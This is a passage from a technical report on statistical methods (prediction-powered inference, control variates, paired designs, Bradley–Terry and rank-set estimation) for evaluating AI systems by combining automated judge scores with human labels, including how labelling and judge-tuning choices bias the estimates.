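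The drawback is that the results depend somewhat on the starting assumptions. Hofer and colleagues use a weak prior that amounts to adding half a pass and half a fail to each group, which can matter when a group has only five answers.

In tests on four sets of ratings with 300 labels, the chain rule intervals were 5–17% narrower than those from human labels alone, and coverage stayed above 95%. A stratified version did better with 300 labels, but it lost its advantage over plain PPI as the number of labels fell to somewhere between 100 and 150. Coverage fell to 86–92% when the researchers used the labels both to define the strata and to choose how many to use. Each additional choice a tester fits to the labels makes this kind of overconfidence more likely.

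R-AutoEval+, a method by Park and colleagues (2025), gives guarantees that hold for any number of labels. It adjusts its reliance on the judge based on the judge's accuracy, and falls back on the human data if the judge is poor. Such guarantees can't assume that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, so they usually need wider intervals. The simplest method, Hoeffding's inequality, would give the chatbot's human-only estimate a margin of 6.8 percentage points instead of 4.5. More refined methods narrow that gap. The extra width is easiest to justify when a wrong decision, such as releasing an unsafe system, would have serious consequences.

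### Current advice by sample size

The most detailed practical advice comes from Arawjo, whose Python package evalstats chooses a method based on the data type and number of items. The package reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels per system. The recommended minimum is 30, and judge-corrected comparisons also require at least 50 items with judge scores.

For a single system with fewer than 100 items, the package uses the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores. For ratings and other bounded scores, it uses a t interval on a log-odds scale, which keeps the interval within the possible range. It also shrinks λ by an amount that depends on how uncertain λ is.

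Arawjo tested judge-corrected versions of nine common significance tests in about 2,000 simulated settings each, where the systems had no real difference between them. False-positive rates stayed close to 5% even with several kinds of judge bias at once, as long as the human labels were a random sample. In a separate check of the whole package, with between 15 and 1,000 items, coverage was close to 95%. These results suggest that reliable inference is possible with as few as 15 labels, but only with methods built for small samples.

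Testing the judge's raw scores instead is unsafe, even if the judge agrees closely with people. For several agreement measures on five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. A consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one system can look statistically significant. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 could still produce false positives 37% of the time.

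Bias can also hide a real difference. Arawjo gives an example with synthetic scores for two versions of a feedback tool on 60 transcripts. The new version was truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but its replies were shorter and the judge gave higher scores to long ones. The judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, although the judge's agreement with people was 0.83. With human labels for 15 transcripts per version, the corrected difference was 1.43 points in favour of the new version, with an interval of 0.53–2.32.

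### When to ignore the judge

It is best to decide whether to use the judge before collecting the main labels, based on ρ² from a separate pilot. If ρ² is estimated from the study's own labels, it can be high by chance. With 15 labels, the estimated ρ² for a useless judge will exceed 0.26 about one time in 20, and with 30 labels it will exceed 0.13 about as often.

The thresholds from Arawjo and the break-even points from Mani and colleagues suggest this rule:

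| Human labels planned | Ignore the judge if |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | Always |
| 15 to 29 | ρ² is below 0.4, or unknown |
| 30 to 99 | ρ² is below 0.2 |
| 100 or more | The labels it would save are worth less than its verdicts cost |

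## Comparing and ranking systems

Most evaluations are run to find out which system is better, and by how much. The control variate still works for these comparisons, but the judge's scores have to track the difference between systems, a win rate or a position in a ranking. A judge can be good at scoring each system's answers but much worse at scoring that difference.

### Score differences on the same inputs

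Suppose the tester wants to compare the running example's chatbot, A, with a new one, B. Both answer the same questions, and people mark both answers to 400 of them. For each question, subtract A's score from B's, once with the human scores and once with the judge's:

D_Y = Y_B − Y_A and D_F = F_B − F_A.

These differences take the place of Y and F in the estimator. The coefficient becomes

λ = Cov(D_Y, D_F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(D_F)),

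and with a very large pool the share of labels saved is the squared correlation between the two differences. If the judge is equally lenient to both chatbots, the leniency disappears in the subtraction. If it favours one of them, the human labels correct for that.

Say people pass 70% of A's answers and 75% of B's. Both chatbots pass on 60% of the questions, only A on 10%, only B on 15%, and neither on 15%. D_Y is then 1, 0 or −1, with variance 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475. The judge has its usual error rates for both chatbots (it passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones), and its mistakes on the two answers are independent. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.2475 = 0.1485 and the variance of D_F is 0.335, so

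ρ² = 0.1485² / (0.2475 × 0.335) = 0.27.

For the pass rates of A and B separately, the same judge has a ρ² of 0.375 and 0.36. Its ρ² is lower for the difference because some questions are hard for both chatbots. Subtracting the human scores removes this shared difficulty, which leaves less variation for the judge to explain. But the judge's mistakes on the two answers don't cancel, so D_F contains both sets. ρ² would fall less if the judge tended to make the same mistake on both answers.

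The tester can treat the judge's two scores, F_A and F_B, as separate controls with their own coefficients, which helps if the judge is more reliable on one system than on the other. Here, doing so would change ρ² by less than 0.001.

### Paired and unpaired designs

In a *paired* design, people score both systems on the same inputs. In an *unpaired* design, each system has its own inputs, as when a company compares logs from two products with different users. The tester then computes a corrected estimate for each system, each with its own λ, and subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two estimates' variances.

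With 400 labels per chatbot and a very large pool, the standard errors of the difference between A and B are, in percentage points:

| Design | Human labels only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Paired | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Pairing alone helps as much as adding the judge to an unpaired study, and it needs no extra labels.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Each dataset has between 11 and 17 systems and more than 1,000 inputs, and people had scored every translation. The table shows how much an unpaired design increased the variance of the estimated difference, averaged over pairs of systems. The last two columns give the metrics' average correlations with human score differences and with the human scores of individual systems.

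| Dataset | Extra variance if unpaired, human labels only | Extra variance if unpaired, with a metric | Correlation of differences | Correlation of individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 128% | 111% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 181% | 167% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 128% | 102% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 16% | 11% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
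| Japanese–English, 2023 | 18% | 12% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 56% | 33% | 0.25 | 0.43 |

On the English–Russian data, an unpaired study with human labels alone would need about 2.8 times as many labels. Pairing helped a little less when combined with a metric, because the metrics tracked differences between systems less closely than they tracked individual scores.

Pairing is the sensible default whenever both systems can run on the same inputs, since it was better in at least 92% of cases on every dataset. In theory, an unpaired design can be better. With human labels alone, this happens if the two systems' scores are negatively correlated. With a judge, it can also happen if the judge is excellent on individual scores but poor on the differences between the systems' scores.

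Gao and colleagues also compared systems using automated judges' scores without correcting them with human labels. They treated each full dataset as the population and repeatedly drew samples with 20 to 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled inputs. One judge was GEMBA, which prompts a language model to score translations on the same scale as the human raters. The 95% intervals from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow, but they contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA's scores with human labels contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

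A stronger metric, MetricX, also had a bias large enough to matter. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, a test on 880 MetricX scores sometimes detected a real difference less often than a test on 80 human labels. With so much more data, an unbiased metric should have detected every difference more often. The combined test was consistently better than human labels alone. (For very small labelled samples, the permutation test is safer.)

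### Ranking metrics by the labels they save

Gao and colleagues propose the *prediction-powered saving ratio* for choosing the metric that will save the most human labels. The ratio is the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences for a pair of systems, averaged over all pairs. A ratio of 0.15 means that the metric would save about 15% of the labels in a typical paired comparison with a very large pool.

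The best metric saved only 9% of the labels on the Chinese–English data and 19% on the English–Chinese data, with the other four datasets in between. On five of the six datasets, switching from an unpaired to a paired design would save more labels than the best metric did.

Researchers usually rank metrics by how well their average scores for whole systems match the human averages, which can give a very different order from ranking them by how many human labels they save. On the Japanese–English data, BLEU, an old word-overlap metric, had a correlation of 0.94 with human scores across systems but would save only 1.6% of the labels. XLsim and CometKiwi-XXL both had a correlation of 0.987, but CometKiwi-XXL would save 10% of the labels and XLsim under 6%.

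Gao and colleagues checked the ratio against real savings by using resampling to find how many labels each comparison needed, with and without each metric, for an 80% chance of detecting the true difference. Across metrics, the total number of labels saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. The correlation is imperfect partly because easy comparisons need few labels even without a metric, so a metric can't save many.

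The ratio also separates metrics more clearly than the usual system-level measures. On the Japanese–English data, it showed statistically significant differences between 500 of the 595 pairs of metrics, compared with 389 for the next best measure. The usual measures are computed from only 17 system averages, while the ratio uses the individual translations. But because the ratio squares the correlation, a metric that reliably prefers bad translations would also get a high ratio. The ratio is therefore useful for choosing a control variate but a poor guide to choosing a metric that will be used alone.

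### Head-to-head win rates

People can compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, instead of scoring each answer separately. The target is then the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which people prefer one model's answer, with a tie counting as half a win. Each prompt has a single human score of 1, 0 or 0.5, so the estimator for one system applies unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues call their version Control Variates Evaluation. The judge scores every pair of replies in the pool from 0 to 1 by how strongly it prefers the first, and people vote on a random sample of the pairs. The method then applies the pool form of the estimator, with β as the coefficient. The tester can first fine-tune the judge on human votes on other models, if those votes already exist.

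Suppose people prefer model A on 54% of the pairs they vote on. The judge's average is 0.60 on those pairs and 0.57 on the whole pool, and β is 0.4. The sample apparently favored A slightly, so the estimate falls to 0.54 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.528.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on two collections of human votes. Chatbot Arena supplied 33,000 votes on 20 models. MT-Bench supplied about 3,400 votes on six. The table gives ρ², averaged over every pair of models with at least 100 votes:

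| Judge | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

All the judges except GPT-4 are reward models small enough to run cheaply. Fine-tuning tripled Skywork's saving on Chatbot Arena, to about twice GPT-4's. With only 100 votes, even a judge whose scores were unrelated to the votes would have an average measured ρ² of about 1%, so the lowest figures may be slightly too high.

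A judge fine-tuned on votes about the models under test could perform better on those models than it would on a new one. Zhou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a separate judge for each model, leaving out every comparison that involved that model, and used the judge only on the comparisons left out. This imitates the release of a new model, when the only existing votes are about older ones. The gain from fine-tuning carried over to the unseen models.

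Fine-tuning the judge is more worthwhile when the tester expects to evaluate many models. The judge is trained once and then reduces the number of human labels needed for each new model, provided the new models don't become so different that its scores stop correlating with people's votes.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether ρ² predicts the real saving in human votes. For each pair of models, they ran the estimate 1,000 times on random samples of votes, with and without the judge, and plotted its average squared error against the number of votes. They used the win rate from all the votes as the truth. If ρ² is right, an estimate using a judge with an average predicted saving of 24.8% should need about 150 human votes to match the error of 200 votes without the judge. When they shrank the human-only curve horizontally by the predicted saving, it almost exactly matched the curve for the control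 variate.

When the judge was combined with human votes, the error also fell towards zero as votes accumulated, which confirms that estimating β from the same votes adds very little bias. Win rates from the judges alone had large errors, including those from GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Skywork. This test used all the available votes to predict the savings, so it supports the formula but is weaker evidence of how well a small pilot would predict them.

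The method can also reduce the use of an expensive judge. When GPT-4's verdicts replaced human votes, using the 2-billion-parameter reward model cut the number of GPT-4 verdicts needed by 23% on Chatbot Arena and 15% on MT-Bench. The result then estimates GPT-4's verdicts, including any biases in them.

### One set of labels for many models

Twenty models make 190 head-to-head comparisons, and few testers could run a separate study of each. If the task has correct answers, people can label the inputs instead of the outputs. Once someone has labelled a photograph "tabby cat", testers can use that label to grade any number of image classifiers.

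Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply PPI++ to this case. Their estimator works for any metric that is an average over inputs. Write φ(f(x), y) for the score that model f earns on input x when the correct label is y. The annotator (the judge, in this report's terms) gives a probability for each possible label, and the automated score is the average of φ under those probabilities:

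F = Σ φ(f(x), y) × P(y), summed over the possible labels y.

The human score is φ with the real label, and the rest is the usual correction.

For accuracy, φ is 1 if the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, so F is the probability the annotator gives to the model's answer. A classifier can be its own annotator. If it predicts "tabby cat" with 80% confidence, F is 0.8. Suppose a classifier's average confidence is 0.85 on the unlabelled images and 0.84 on the labelled ones, where it is right 76% of the time. It is overconfident by 8 points on the labelled images, so with λ = 1 the corrected accuracy is 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77.

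Boyeau and colleagues tried this on five ResNet image classifiers, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The effective sample size was about 50% larger than the number of labels. Plain PPI did about as well as PPI++, probably because the classifiers' confidence predicted their accuracy well.

The second test ranked seven protein language models by how well their predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements. When both are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation is the average of their product, so it fits the framework. An eighth model, VESPA, served as the annotator, predicting the laboratory measurements. PPI++ again raised the effective sample size by about 50%, but plain PPI did worse than using the laboratory measurements alone. With CARP, a mediocre annotator, PPI++ still raised the effective sample size by about 10%. When the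 annotator's predictions had no correlation with the measurements, PPI++ set λ close to zero and gave no improvement.

### Bradley–Terry scores

For chatbots there is often no correct label, only votes between pairs of replies. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such votes into one score per model. It gives each model a strength ζ and assumes that the chance of B beating A is

1 / (1 + e^(ζ_A − ζ_B)).

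Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 raises the stronger model's chance to about 60%. Only the differences matter, so the tester can fix one model's strength at zero. Votes on one pair also help estimate the difference between other pairs. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, the estimated strengths will put A above B even if nobody has compared those two directly.

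Logistic regression fits the strengths by finding the values with the lowest *loss*, a measure of how badly the predicted chances of winning match the votes. At the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

The judge's votes enter through the loss. Boyeau and colleagues minimise

human loss (labelled) + λ × [judge loss (unlabelled) − judge loss (labelled)],

where each loss is an average per vote. For any given set of strengths, the bracket is zero on average because the two samples come from the same population, however biased the judge is. This is the control variate estimator again, applied to the loss instead of a pass rate. With λ = 0, it reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry fit on human votes.

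They tested it on 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes about 20 models. The effective sample size rose by 20–25% with gpt-4o-mini as the judge, and the estimated rankings were closer to the ranking from all the human votes. Across all the judges they tried, the effective sample size rose by 20–35%, which reduces the number of human labels needed by 17–26%. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues found for win rates with their fine-tuned judges.

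The method assumes that the labelled comparisons are a random sample, but a live leaderboard may use earlier votes to choose the next comparison, for instance by pairing closely ranked models more often. Because the Bradley–Terry model only approximates people's preferences, its scores depend on which pairs appear most often. Two sampling policies can therefore produce different rankings from the same voters, even with unlimited votes.

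Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, deal with this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. They also give each pair of models its own λ, since the judge may be more reliable on some pairs than on others. In large samples, the estimates are never less precise than those from the same weighted method without the judge. In experiments on synthetic data, the method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision, partly by steering comparisons towards cheaper models. The platform still has to choose some comparisons at random unless the judge is perfect.

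### Ranking sets

A ranked list of models doesn't show how uncertain the order is. Sargent and colleagues describe an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) gives each model a range of possible positions, called a *rank-set*. With k models, the best position in the range is 1 plus the number of models that are clearly better, and the worst is k minus the number that are clearly worse. For example, if one of five models is clearly worse than one rival and clearly better than two others, its rank-set is 2 to 3.

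The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's win rate against a randomly chosen rival, using PPI++ to combine human and judge votes. This needs no Bradley–Terry assumption.
2. Build a joint confidence region for all the win rates. It has the shape of an ellipsoid, with one dimension per model.
3. For each pair of models, check whether the region includes any point where their win rates are equal. If it doesn't, one of them is clearly better.

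In large samples, there is at least a 95% chance that every rank-set contains its system's true rank. Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4 as judges. Rank-sets based on a judge's votes alone were often inconsistent with human preferences, and those that combined human and judge votes were more likely to contain the true ranks.

Limiting the chance of any error in a full ranking requires larger differences between models than a single comparison does. With the ellipsoid method and 20 models, one model ranks above another only if their estimated win rates differ by at least 5.6 standard errors. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% error rate among the 190 pairs, requires about 3.65. A single comparison planned in advance requires 1.96. A tester who only wants to know whether a new model beats the current one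 is better off testing just that pair.

Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is also less sensitive than computing an interval for their paired difference. Boyeau and colleagues treat two models as tied if their corrected intervals overlap. For chatbots A and B, the ordinary 95% intervals would stop overlapping only when the estimated gap reached 6.9 points. With the same labels, the interval for the paired difference would exclude zero at 4.2 points.

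### Search and retrieval systems

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of prediction-powered inference to rank language-model systems. It evaluates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents a search engine has found. ARES trains small judge models to check whether the documents are relevant and whether the answer is faithful to them, then uses a small set of human labels to correct the judges' scores. Chatzi and colleagues point out that ARES produces a single ranking with no guarantee that the order is right.

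Search engines raise a further problem because people label documents, but the metric is calculated for each query. *Precision@K* is the share of the top K results that are relevant. If three of the top four results for a query are relevant, its Precision@4 is 0.75.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extends PPI++ to metrics of this kind. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and the method sums the metric over every possible combination of relevant and irrelevant results, weighted by probability. For Precision@K, this equals the average of the K probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 give an automated score of 0.6. The human and automated scores each cover a whole query, so n is the number of queries. Labelling four results for each of 30 queries gives n = 30, because results for the same query tend to be good or bad together.

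A short follow-up by Divekar (2026), *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, gives results for ESCI, a benchmark of shopping searches, with 30 labelled queries and 60,000 unlabelled ones:

| Judge | Standard error of Precision@4 (points) | Effective sample size | Cost of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 30 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 40 | $79 |
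| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 48 | $946 |

Spending $946 to gain the equivalent of 18 labelled queries is worthwhile only if labels are very expensive. But Divekar found that 3,000 unlabelled queries gave almost the same standard error as 60,000, and using 3,000 would cut the cost to about $47 for Sonnet and $4 for Haiku.

Divekar also describes a test at Amazon on three versions of a production search system, using 8,400 judge verdicts and 100 human labels that took experts two hours to collect. The corrected estimates ranked the versions in the same order as a later live experiment, in which the winner increased daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random guess would put three versions in the right order one time in six.

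The judge's raw scores couldn't separate the three versions. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that inflated all the scores by similar amounts. A bias that was identical for every version would cancel out when comparing them, so the judge probably also understated the differences between versions, as the judge in the running example does.

### Measured savings

The studies report their gains in different units. If the effective sample size rises by a fraction g, the saving in labels is g/(1 + g), so a 50% rise saves a third of them. If the standard error falls to a fraction r of its old value, the saving is 1 − r². In the same units, the results are:

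| Study | Target | Systems compared | Judge | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Score difference | 11–17 translation systems in each of six datasets | The best metric for each dataset, from the MetricX and COMET families | 9–19% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Win rate | 20 chatbots, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | 12% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Win rate | 20 chatbots, Chatbot Arena | Skywork 8B, fine-tuned | 25% |
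| Zhou and colleagues | Win rate | 6 chatbots, MT-Bench | GPT-4 or fine-tuned Skywork 8B | 12–13% |
| Boyeau and colleagues | Bradley–Terry scores | 20 chatbots, Chatbot Arena | gpt-4o-mini and other language models | 17–26% |
| Boyeau and colleagues | Accuracy | 5 ResNet image classifiers | Each classifier's own confidence | About 33% |
| Boyeau and colleagues | Correlation with laboratory data | 7 protein language models | VESPA | About 33% |
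| Divekar | Precision@4 | Search results, ESCI | Claude 3 Haiku | 25% |
| Divekar | Precision@4 | Search results, ESCI | Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% |

Most of these figures are better than the 7–13% that Chaganty and colleagues measured in 2018, but even the largest corresponds to a multiplier of only 1.6, well short of the doubling in the factor-two theorem. The savings are larger for a single system's score than for comparisons between chatbots or translation systems. For score differences, this is partly because subtracting one score from the other removes shared difficulty. For votes between chatbots, disagreement among the voters is another likely cause.

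The language models used as judges also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may track human preferences more closely. But when Zhou and colleagues compared judges on Chatbot Arena, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on votes from the same site saved about twice as many human labels as GPT-4 did, so a tester who already has human votes should try fine-tuning a small judge before paying for a large one.

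## When the estimate is no longer unbiased

A small standard error is only useful if the estimate is centred on the right number. The control variate estimate is centred there, however bad the judge, if the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same population, the judge scores both in the same way, and the human scores measure what the tester wants to know. Real evaluations often break one of these conditions. The standard error does not reflect the resulting bias, because it only measures how much the estimate would vary if the tester repeated the same flawed study.

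Write E_L for an expected value over the labelled items and E_U for one over the unlabelled items. For a fixed λ, the bias of the estimate is

(E_L[Y] − θ) − λ(E_L[F] − E_U[F]).

The first bracket is the bias of the human labels alone, and the rest comes from the correction. Random labelling makes both brackets zero. With λ = 1, the whole expression equals the judge's average error on the unlabelled items minus its average error on the labelled ones. Plain PPI therefore removes the judge's bias only if that bias is the same in both samples.

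### Labelled answers that are not a random draw

Suppose half the prompts in a pool are in English. The judge's pass rate is 2 points too high on the English half and 10 points too high on the other half, so it is 6 points too high overall. The labellers read only English, so they label only English answers. Plain PPI therefore subtracts only 2 points, which leaves the estimate 4 points too high.

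The interval doesn't widen to account for the bias. With a standard error of about 2 points, as for plain PPI in the running example, a 95% interval would contain the true pass rate only about half the time. Four times as many English labels would halve the standard error and cut its coverage to about 2%.

Sometimes the error comes entirely from the judge. If people would pass 70% of the answers in both halves, the English labels alone would give the right rate, and the correction adds the 4 points of error (2.4 points with λ = 0.6). In other cases the error comes from the labels. If people would pass 74% of the English answers and 66% of the rest, the English labels alone are 4 points too high. If the judge also passes 76% of both halves, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 74% whatever λ is.

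For this reason, comparing the judge's average on the two samples is not a sufficient check. A large gap suggests that the labelling wasn't random, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that it was. It is better to also compare the samples by language, topic, length and source. Here, that would show that one sample is entirely English and the other about half English.

Judges' errors differ between groups of answers. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the replies.

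A sample can stop being random even if the tester drew it properly. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that crowdworkers may decline to rate highly sensitive content, and that busy physicians may rate complex outputs less often than medical students do. In one of the paper's datasets, the organisers had excluded 15.4% of raters for failing attention checks. In another, 6.9% of participants completed a background survey but never rated anything.

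**Inverse-probability weighting** can remove this bias if every kind of answer has some labels. It weights each labelled answer by the inverse of its chance of being labelled. Suppose the judge overrates English answers by 2 points and other answers by 10, and people label 300 of 5,000 English answers and 100 of 5,000 others. Each English label then stands for about 17 answers, and each other label for 50. Without weights, the judge's measured bias would be (300 × 2 + 100 × 10)/400 = 4 points, and plain PPI would be 2 points too high. With weights, the measured bias is the correct (5,000 × 2 + 5,000 × 10)/10,000 = 6 points. The uneven weights reduce precision, so the 400 labels give only about as much precision as 300 equally weighted ones.

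When the tester chose unequal probabilities on purpose, the weights are exact. Otherwise the tester has to estimate the probabilities from features recorded for every item. That requires two assumptions:

- Every kind of answer had some chance of getting a label. No weight can make up for a language that nobody labelled.
- Among answers with the same recorded features, the chance of getting a label didn't depend on the human score.

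Boyeau and colleagues give a version of AutoEval for labelled inputs that come from a different distribution than the target population. Each labelled input x gets a weight w(x), which is how much more common such inputs are in the target population than among the labelled ones. The estimate is

(λ/N) Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(Yᵢ − λFᵢ),

with the first sum over the unlabelled items and the second over the labelled ones. The paper's supplement prints the weight on the human score only. It has to multiply the judge's score as well, or the judge's two averages describe different populations and don't cancel. Their Bradley–Terry estimator for head-to-head votes takes weights in the same way, on each vote's loss.

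This method assumes that the tester knows w and that a given input would get the same labels in both populations. Boyeau and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, choosing the labelled photographs according to the probability a classifier assigned to one particular class. Unweighted 90% intervals contained the true accuracy 50% of the time with 50 labels and 16% with 500. Weighted intervals contained it 91–94% of the time. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives further estimators for shifted inputs by treating PPI as a form of AIPW.

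Weighting fails when labellers skip answers because of the score they would have given, for instance when a reply is too disturbing to read. Song and colleagues show that every method is then biased, including the plain average of the human labels. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, simulated both kinds of non-response for language models that imitate survey respondents. When non-response depended only on recorded characteristics, a doubly robust estimate was within 0.03 of the truth as long as one of its two models was right, although some 95% intervals contained the truth only 88–94% of the time. The bias was about 0.23, and the intervals almost never contained the truth, when non-response depended on the missing answer itself.

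This is much easier to prevent than to repair. The tester can record every answer sent out for labelling and follow up on any that come back blank. If a few stay blank, a worst-case calculation shows how much they could change the pass rate. Suppose labellers return 380 of 400 verdicts, including 266 passes. The observed pass rate is 70%, but the rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 66.5%, if all the missing verdicts were fails, to 71.5%, if they were all passes.

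### A judge tuned on the labels

Using the same labels to improve the judge and to correct it also biases the estimate. The judge then makes smaller errors on those items than elsewhere, so the correction is too small and the estimate moves towards the judge's raw average.

In the extreme case, a fine-tuned judge memorises all 400 labels. Its measured bias is then zero, so the plain PPI estimate is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers, 75% in the running example, with a margin of about one point. This is the uncorrected judge average, but human labels appear to have confirmed it.

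Editing the judge's prompt can bias the estimate in the same way, on a smaller scale. If a tester rewrites the prompt until the judge's pass rate on the labelled answers matches the human one, the measured bias will be zero, even if the judge is biased on the other 9,600 answers. Picking the best of several judges using the labels used for the final estimate is a milder form of the same mistake. If the judge does clearly worse on a few dozen newly labelled answers than on the original ones, that is a sign that the estimate is biased.

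The simple remedy is to use separate labels for tuning, but that leaves fewer for the estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a way to use every label for both purposes:

1. Divide the labelled items at random into K equal groups, usually five or ten.
2. For each group, train a judge on the labels in all the other groups. This produces K slightly different judges.
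3. Score each labelled item with the judge whose training left out that item's group.
4. Score the unlabelled items with all K judges and average the results.
5. Subtract the average error on the labelled items from the average score on the unlabelled ones.

If fⱼ is the judge trained without group j, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/KN) Σⱼ Σᵢ fⱼ(unlabelled item i) − (1/n) Σⱼ Σ_{i in group j} (fⱼ(labelled item i) − Yᵢ).

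The items in each judge's left-out group are as new to it as the unlabelled ones, so its expected average score is the same on both and the bias cancels. This applies the idea of cross-fitting λ to the judge itself.

The intervals also assume that, as the number of labels grows, the K judges' scores become nearly identical up to a constant. Zrnic and Candès say this is difficult to verify for complex models, but the intervals had the right coverage in their experiments. In one, they estimated the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015 from satellite images and 319 to 957 field labels. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than setting some labels aside for training, and its intervals varied less from one random split to the next.

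In their work on power analysis, Chen and colleagues show that in large samples cross-prediction has the same variance formula as a fixed judge, so the usual planning formulas still apply. *CollabEval* (2026) uses cross-prediction to evaluate AI models.

When the judge is a language model, the extra verdicts can be expensive. Running ten versions of a prompt on all 9,600 unlabelled answers would take 96,000 verdicts. The tester can instead give each version its own random tenth of those answers, which also leaves the estimate unbiased. Cross-prediction adds the least computation when the tuning only fits a small regression to recalibrate existing scores.

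All tuning has to happen inside the procedure, after the dataset is divided. Song and colleagues warn against choosing settings on the full dataset first. If an engineer has read all 400 labels while improving the prompt, dividing them into groups afterward doesn't remove their influence on the prompt, so the final estimate needs new labels.

### A judge or system that changes between the samples

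Testers often label a pilot in one month and score the full pool in another. Between the two, the provider may update the model without changing its name, or a colleague may edit the prompt. The judge's input can also differ, for example if it included a reference answer only for the labelled items, or if the software cut long answers short in one run.

If the judge's average rises by d points on the unlabelled answers for such a reason, the estimate rises by λd. The shift can be large. Ahmad and colleagues raised the benchmark accuracy reported by a judge by 26.8 points by including more accepted than rejected answers among the examples in its prompt. If the labelled sample used the balanced prompt and the unlabelled sample used the unbalanced one, an estimate with λ = 0.6 would be about 16 points too high. An equal imbalance towards rejected answers had no such effect, so in their tests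 this mistake could only inflate the system's score.

The repair needs no new human labels because, as Fiedler notes, a tester who changes the judge can rerun the new version on the answers people have already labelled. It is safest to score the labelled and unlabelled samples in one run, in random order, and to save the model version and exact prompt with every score.

Stored answers also help when a system's score changes over time and either the system or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem. If today's judge scores the same answers differently than it did last month, the judge has changed.

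A new version of the system is a harder case because the old labels describe the old system's answers. Suppose people passed 70% of the answers from the running example's chatbot and would pass 90% of the answers from a new version. The judge's pass rate rises from 72% to 84%. With the old labels and λ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.772, almost 13 points too low. A coefficient that minimises variance is not designed to adjust old labels for a new system. Lee and colleagues instead use the judge's error rates, which can work with old labels if those rates stay the same. The control variate requires human labels for some of the new system's answers.

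### Human labels that measure the wrong thing

If labellers wrongly pass 5% of all answers and make no other mistakes, the expected estimate is 5 percentage points too high for any fixed λ, with any judge and any number of labels.

Comparing the judge's scores with the labellers' won't reveal an error they share, and the error may even increase the apparent saving. If both overrate fluent answers with wrong facts, their scores agree more closely and ρ² goes up.

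Random mistakes can also cause bias. When the target is the average opinion of a group of raters, disagreement within the group only adds variance. But if each answer is either right or wrong, careless labelling pulls the measured rate towards 50%. If labellers misjudge 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, they will report a true pass rate of 90% as 82%. Even a tiny error rate is serious when failures are rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful and labellers misjudge 1% of all outputs, they will report a harm rate of about 2%.

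An expert can recheck a random subsample of the labels to find such errors. The tester can then treat the expert's verdict as the human score and use the ordinary labels as another cheap control variate. Boyeau and colleagues suggest using their method this way, to combine crowd-sourced labels with a smaller number of expert labels.

Even careful raters can give the wrong answer if their opinions differ from those of the people the evaluation is meant to represent. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a healthcare chatbot with mostly older, female users. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, so their average rating of the chatbot may not match its users'.

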